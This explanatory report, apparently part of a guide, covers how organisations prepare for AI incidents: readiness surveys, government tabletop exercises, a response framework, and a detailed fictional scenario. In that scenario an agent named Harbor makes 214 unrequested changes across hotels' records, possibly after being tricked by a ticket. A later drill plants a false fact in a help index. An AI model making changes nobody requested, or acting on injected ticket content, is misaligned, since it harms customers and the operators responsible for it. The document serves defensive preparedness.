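Grant Thornton uses both "tested" and "practiced" to describe the plans of the same one in five. Either word could cover anything from an hour's discussion to a full restoration from backup. Some of the other four in five have a documented playbook, according to The Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit*.

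In a separate report on manufacturers, Grant Thornton (2026) gives a figure of 7 per cent, the lowest of the ten industries, which don't include retail. The survey included 100 manufacturers, so the true share could plausibly be from 3 to 14 per cent.

Deloitte's 21 per cent measures the maturity of governance, so it does not confirm Grant Thornton's 20 per cent. Governance covers questions such as which decisions an agent may make alone and who audits them. A company could have settled all of these and still have no working way to shut the agent off. Deloitte prints the questions behind its charts but not the one behind this figure, so respondents may have understood "mature" differently. All the companies used AI daily, but 77 per cent used agents minimally or not at all, and many of those had little to govern. A comment from Deloitte's interviews is more useful to responders. One AI leader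 discovered that the company had no clear inventory of the models and tools it was running, which would make an incident hard to contain.

ISACA's survey is the most relevant to incident response because security staff reported whether they run exercises. Eight per cent run AI exercises regularly and 17 per cent include AI incidents in broader exercises, so about a quarter practise in some form. Another 16 per cent plan to start. These shares and the 64 per cent who have never run an exercise add up to 105 per cent, presumably because those who plan to start have also never run one.

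Mascellino (2026), in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, puts the share without exercises in the same survey at 71 per cent. With more than 1,800 answers, sampling error would rarely exceed about two percentage points, so the two figures must describe different groups or different answers. The higher figure may be for Europe, where Hinton notes that organisations run fewer exercises.

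ISACA also found that 48 per cent of respondents either had no AI playbook or didn't know whether they had one. For a responder the two are much the same, since nobody can follow a playbook that the security team doesn't know about.

About 20 per cent of the business leaders surveyed by Grant Thornton and 25 per cent of the security staff surveyed by ISACA report some kind of test. The exact percentages are unreliable, because executives may overstate how well they have prepared and the surveys' sponsors have a reason to emphasise poor preparation. Still, it seems unlikely that a majority practises regularly, even allowing for these biases.

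### Why incident counts don't give rates

Roval AI's *When an AI agent causes harm*, a vendor's guide, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. It attributes these totals to two reports from 2025, but one of them, from IBM, came out in July, before the full year could be counted. The guide also attributes to Grant Thornton a finding that 97 per cent of respondents expect a serious incident involving an AI agent within a year, but that finding isn't on Grant Thornton's survey page.

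Even an accurate total doesn't measure risk, because it depends on three quantities:

reported incidents = systems in use × incidents per system × share of incidents that someone reports

The 55 per cent rise in reports between 2024 and 2025 is hard to interpret because nobody has reliable figures for the number of systems or the share of incidents that people report. If the number of systems doubled and the share reported stayed the same, incidents per system fell by about 22 per cent. If the number of systems stayed level but journalists became one and a half times as likely to cover an incident, nearly all of the rise came from publicity. The database also includes harms such as deepfakes, which a team responsible for a support assistant won't handle.

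The incidents behind OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks for agents don't show how common each risk is, because researchers look harder for some failures than for others. For example, cascading failures, in which one agent's error passes to others, are eighth on the list. Real examples show that these failures happen, but not whether they are rarer than the risks ranked above them.

A company can calculate a rate for its own systems because it knows how many sessions it has run. If the furniture retailer reviews a month's 400 record changes and finds two that no customer requested, the rate is 1 in 200. If it finds none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 133, so there is still reason to keep reviewing changes.

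### CISA's exercises and later ones

On 13 June 2024, CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, from companies including OpenAI, NVIDIA and Amazon Web Services and agencies including the FBI and NSA. According to CyberScoop (2024), cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom observed.

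The participants worked through how they would share information and coordinate in response to an attack on a system that used AI. Some of them told Axios that such an attack requires a different playbook from the typical hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). This is informed opinion, not a measured result. With 50 people in the room for four hours, each could have spoken for less than five minutes on average. An exercise of that size can show which organisations don't know whom to call, but not whether any one team could contain an attack.

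CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, held later that year, that tested a draft of the agency's collaboration playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems. CISA planned to include lessons from both exercises in the final playbook, which it published in January 2025. The agency doesn't appear to have published scores or a list of what went wrong, so outsiders can't tell which parts of the playbook the exercises changed.

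More recent exercises with published reports have mostly involved governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions run by the European branch of RAND, a research organisation, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members facing a simulated crisis. RAND has also published results from four runs of one American scenario, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. Repeating a scenario with new people helps organisers see which decisions follow from the facts and which depend on who is taking part. A company with several on-call teams could run the same scenario with each of them.

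Participants in these exercises practise national decisions, such as what to recommend to a president, rather than how to find the right log quickly. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, offers an exercise closer to the scale of an ordinary company. Participants spend 60 minutes role-playing decisions about a fictional AI system that has gone wrong, which is long enough to discover that nobody knows who owns the system.

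### Testing a framework by simulation

Tuscano and Pagna Disso developed a response framework for generative AI called GenAI-IRF and tested it in controlled scenarios. It sorts incidents into six recurring types and provides a structured playbook. AI-security practitioners from universities, finance and technology companies also reviewed it. The study's abstract reports three results:

| Measure | Result | What it shows |
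|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (κ) | 0.88 | Different people usually gave an incident the same label |
| System Usability Scale | 86.4 out of 100 | Users found the framework easy to use |
| Time to resolve incidents | Shorter than with baseline procedures | It may help in a simulation |

The statistic κ (kappa) corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

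If the six types were equally common, two people choosing at random would agree about 17 per cent of the time, and a κ of 0.88 would mean that the raters agreed in about 90 per cent of cases. That is a good result, since a team can't choose the right playbook if its members disagree about the type of incident. But raters can agree on the wrong label, and written scenarios are tidier than real incidents, in which different causes can produce the same log entry.

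The usability score comes from a ten-question survey on which about 68 is typical. It measures how people felt about the framework, not whether they made better decisions with it. The abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the time saved. The framework's designers also ran the evaluation, so an independent team should run the next test, using incidents the designers haven't seen.

### Whether practice improves a real response

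Security professionals widely believe that exercises improve readiness. In the commentary *Train as you fight* (2026), Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argue from experience that government agencies need realistic, military-style exercises because checklists and plans don't expose operational blind spots. Kathy Hsu, also arguing from experience, writes in FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) that a completed assessment can't establish whether today's defences and procedures will work together. Hsu wants agencies and infrastructure operators to judge exercises by shared criteria.

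No published study appears to compare real AI incidents at organisations that had held exercises with those at organisations that hadn't. Such a comparison could also mislead, because organisations that hold exercises probably have larger teams and better logs, and might respond faster even without the exercises.

Randomly assigning some teams to practise would solve this, but it would take many teams. Suppose practice cuts the average time to contain an incident from 60 minutes to 45, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. A trial would need about 63 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and each team would need to face a comparable incident. Researchers could more easily give every team the same unannounced drill a few months later. That would show whether practice improves performance in a drill, which is weaker evidence than results from real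 attacks but better than any now available.

The case for exercises doesn't depend entirely on such a trial. If a team discovers during an exercise that its emergency number is wrong or the on-call engineer lacks a permission, it can fix the fault and check the repair the same day.

### An exercise in full

*The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026) is a detailed tabletop scenario from Synergetic Solutions, a company that sells help with running such exercises. The fictional company in the scenario, Ferncliff Bookings, has 35 employees and sells reservation software to hotels. Its agent, Harbor, reads support tickets, drafts replies and makes small changes itself, such as correcting a guest's name. Harbor's credential lets it read and change every hotel's records. Ferncliff's policy is to replace credentials every 90 days, but nobody added Harbor's to the replacement list.

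The six participants are the head of engineering, Harbor's owner, another engineer, the support lead, the head of product and the chief executive. The first two columns below condense the published scenario. The last two adapt its questions and add items for an observer to record.

| Time | New fact | Decision due | What the observer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:15 | A hotel reports that six reservations changed overnight; the change log names Harbor, but the hotel hasn't opened a ticket for three weeks | Is this an incident, and who leads? | When someone first suggests an AI incident |
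| 08:25 | Harbor made 214 changes for 19 customers between 02:40 and 03:55, all tagged with one ticket from another customer | Stop Harbor, or only its changes? | Whether anyone saves its memory and context before a restart |
| 08:35 | If a request omits the customer's ID, the internal system returns every customer's data | Is this a bug, an attack or both? | What evidence the team asks for |
| 08:45 | Four more hotels complain, and two have guests arriving today | Who calls them, and what do they say? | Whether the message separates facts from guesses |
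| 09:00 | The model provider announced an update the evening before | Return to the old version? | When the team can name the version that ran overnight |
| 09:15 | The internal system's own log shows Harbor's credential exporting all guest records at 01:10 from an unfamiliar address | What else could the holder reach? | When someone first asked for this log |
| 09:30 | There are two credentials with the same name; a former contractor's account created one of them 11 days ago | Which to revoke, and what to save first? | Whether anyone plans to test the old credentials |
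| 09:45 | The chief executive asks whether the guest records have left the company | Is this a data breach, and who decides? | What the team treats as known, suspected and unknown |

The scenario is good practice because each early explanation is plausible. The ticket was for changes to "other properties in my group", so Harbor may have misread it or been tricked by it. The optional ID explains how a single request could affect unrelated hotels. The model update is a convenient reason to blame the provider. But none of these explains an export that happened 88 minutes before the ticket was created. Ferncliff may have both a faulty agent and a thief with its credential, who would still have access after the agent was repaired.

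The scenario leaves open whether the contractor was involved. The facilitator shouldn't give the team an answer even if they want one, because real responders often have to act without knowing. The team can disable the account without accusing anybody, since a stranger could have taken it over.

Ferncliff should copy the logs, which takes minutes, and revoke both credentials. One of the published questions suggests that revoking the credential would stop the harm but destroy a lead. However, the records of the credential's past use should survive in the system's own log if the team saves them. The team would lose the chance to watch the intruder's next move, but that isn't worth the risk while every hotel's guest records are exposed.

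The last decision is also harder than it looks, because Ferncliff probably handles most guest data on the hotels' behalf. Under GDPR, it would then have to tell the hotels without undue delay, and they might have to report to their authorities. If the team waited until it had proved what the thief did with the data, it would use up the hotels' time as well as its own.

Three changes make the exercise more useful as a test:

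- Release some facts on request. In the published version, the decisive log arrives at a fixed time, so a team that never thought of it looks as good as one that asked at once. The facilitator should hand it over as soon as someone asks, and read it out at 09:15 only if nobody has.
- Split the team for ratings. After each fact, the technical staff and the business staff write down the incident's type and severity separately, before they discuss them.
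- Make one real phone call. When the team decides to contact the model provider, someone dials the number in the plan.

The session takes about two hours, plus 45 minutes to discuss what went wrong. The facilitator should not know the team's plan so well that they fill gaps in it without noticing.

### What to measure

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Time to recognise an AI incident | The facilitator reads out the hotel's report | The team says that the agent, or an attack on it, may be the cause and opens a case |
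| Agreement on type and severity | Not timed | Both groups have rated the incident after all eight facts |
| Time to name the model, data and tools | The team opens a case | It has identified each from a record, not from memory |
| Time to reach the provider | Someone dials | A person who can look up a request by its identifier answers |

The phone call is the only real response time in the table. The first and third times measure discussion, so they are useful mainly for comparison with the same company's next exercise. Participants in a tabletop exercise get a log as soon as they ask for it, but finding one in a real incident may take an hour and require a permission that nobody in the room has.

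For severity, a simple percentage of matching ratings hides how far apart the groups are. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) also uses quadratic weighted kappa, a measure that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap between paired ratings ÷ average squared gap if the ratings were paired at random)

Suppose the two groups rate Ferncliff's incident from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) after each of the eight facts:

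| Group | 08:15 | 08:25 | 08:35 | 08:45 | 09:00 | 09:15 | 09:30 | 09:45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Business | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The technical and business ratings agree six times out of eight, or 75 per cent. The average squared gap is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. Pairing every technical rating with every business rating gives an average squared gap of 1.25, so the weighted κ is 1 − 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8.

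If they disagree only at 09:00, when the business staff accept the model-update theory and rate the incident 1, the groups agree 88 per cent of the time, but the weighted κ falls to about 0.67. This disagreement is more dangerous, because half the team would be ready to stand down while the other half was still looking for an intruder. The κ is rough because it comes from only eight ratings, all from one incident. The team will learn more by asking why the groups disagreed at 09:00 than by comparing its κ with another company's.

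Measures like these lose their value if managers turn them into targets. Great Circle's *The incident metrics mirage* (2026) describes how people close incidents too early to meet targets for resolution time, and stop declaring marginal incidents to meet targets for reducing the count. A target for recognising AI incidents quickly would encourage staff to blame the agent by default. An occasional exercise in which the agent did not cause the problem can check for this. For example, a hotel employee might have made the changes through a login that Harbor shares. If the team still declares an AI incident after seeing that evidence, it is relying on what it expects from the exercise.

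### What discussion can't test

During a tabletop exercise, someone says "we revoke the token" and the facilitator moves on. Staff at Cline thought they had revoked their token, but they had deleted the wrong one. That step would have passed in a tabletop exercise, but a live drill can reveal this kind of mistake.

| Drill | What staff do | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke access | On a test copy, the on-call engineer revokes a credential after hearing that a stranger has it | The system that used to accept the credential refuses it, and the logs survive |
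| Restore an index | Staff add a harmless false fact to a test copy of the help pages, let the assistant use it, then rebuild the index | The false fact is gone from the index, stored answers and memory, and genuine later edits remain |
| Call the provider | The on-call engineer phones the emergency contact at night and asks about a test request | A person finds the request and explains how to preserve its records |
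| Read hostile evidence | Responders give their AI tool the log of an old attack | The tool analyses the log, or staff switch to a fallback model that does |

For the restoration drill, the retailer could add a sentence saying that Alder sofas have seven legs. Staff then ask the test assistant about sofa legs so the false fact also enters its stored answers and memory. After the rebuild, they ask again in several ways and search for the sentence. They should also add a genuine recall notice after making the backup. If the notice disappears in the rebuild, the team has removed a true fact that customers need along with the false one.

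The team should time each step separately, because a three-hour restoration may include two hours of waiting for someone with the right password, which a faster server won't shorten.

The provider should agree to the test call in advance, because an unexpected drill could take support staff away from a real emergency. The engineer should use the support line specified in the contract. One successful call is weak evidence that the provider answers reliably. If it answers promptly only 80 per cent of the time at night, the chance of four prompt answers in a row is still about 41 per cent.

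Revoking the assistant's real credential during a drill could interrupt the service, so the retailer should rehearse on a test copy first. It can then repeat the drill in production during a quiet hour, with a new credential ready. One person outside the drill should know it is happening, and everyone should know the phrase that stops the drill if a real incident begins.

Discussion is still better for testing some decisions, because a company can't ask real hotels to prepare for guests whose bookings may be wrong, or tell customers that a stranger has their data, just to see how well staff handle the calls.

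### How often to practise

Microsoft calls for at least one tabletop exercise a year with an AI-specific scenario that involves a new type of harm or an unclear cause. It also wants exercises to cover how to protect responders, who may have to read disturbing material for hours when a model has produced harmful content. A facilitator can test this by announcing halfway through that the incident commander has to go home. The Coalition for Secure AI's preparation phase includes tabletop exercises and exercises in which one team attacks and another defends.

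Some organisations hold exercises every quarter instead of every year. The choice depends on what can go wrong between exercises. If an off switch stops working at a random moment, an annual test will find the fault after six months on average, a quarterly test after about six weeks and a monthly test after about two weeks. People's knowledge goes out of date more slowly, unless the company hires new on-call staff or changes its provider.

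Tabletop exercises also take more staff time than live drills. A three-hour exercise for six people takes 18 hours of work, or 72 hours a year if held quarterly. A live drill that occupies two people for half an hour takes one hour, or 12 hours a year if held monthly. The retailer would do well to hold one full tabletop exercise a year and a short live drill every month, rotating through the four drills so that each is run three times a year. Checking that the edit tool can be switched off takes only a few minutes, so staff could add that to every drill. A company whose agents move money or give medical advice has more reason to hold the full exercise every quarter.

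The retailer should repeat the relevant drill, without waiting for the next scheduled date, whenever it gives an agent a new tool, changes providers or changes who is on call at night. Roval AI also recommends rerunning a real incident as a simulation with a wider group within ten business days. By then the team should have made its first repairs, and the rerun will show whether people who weren't on duty during the incident can use them.
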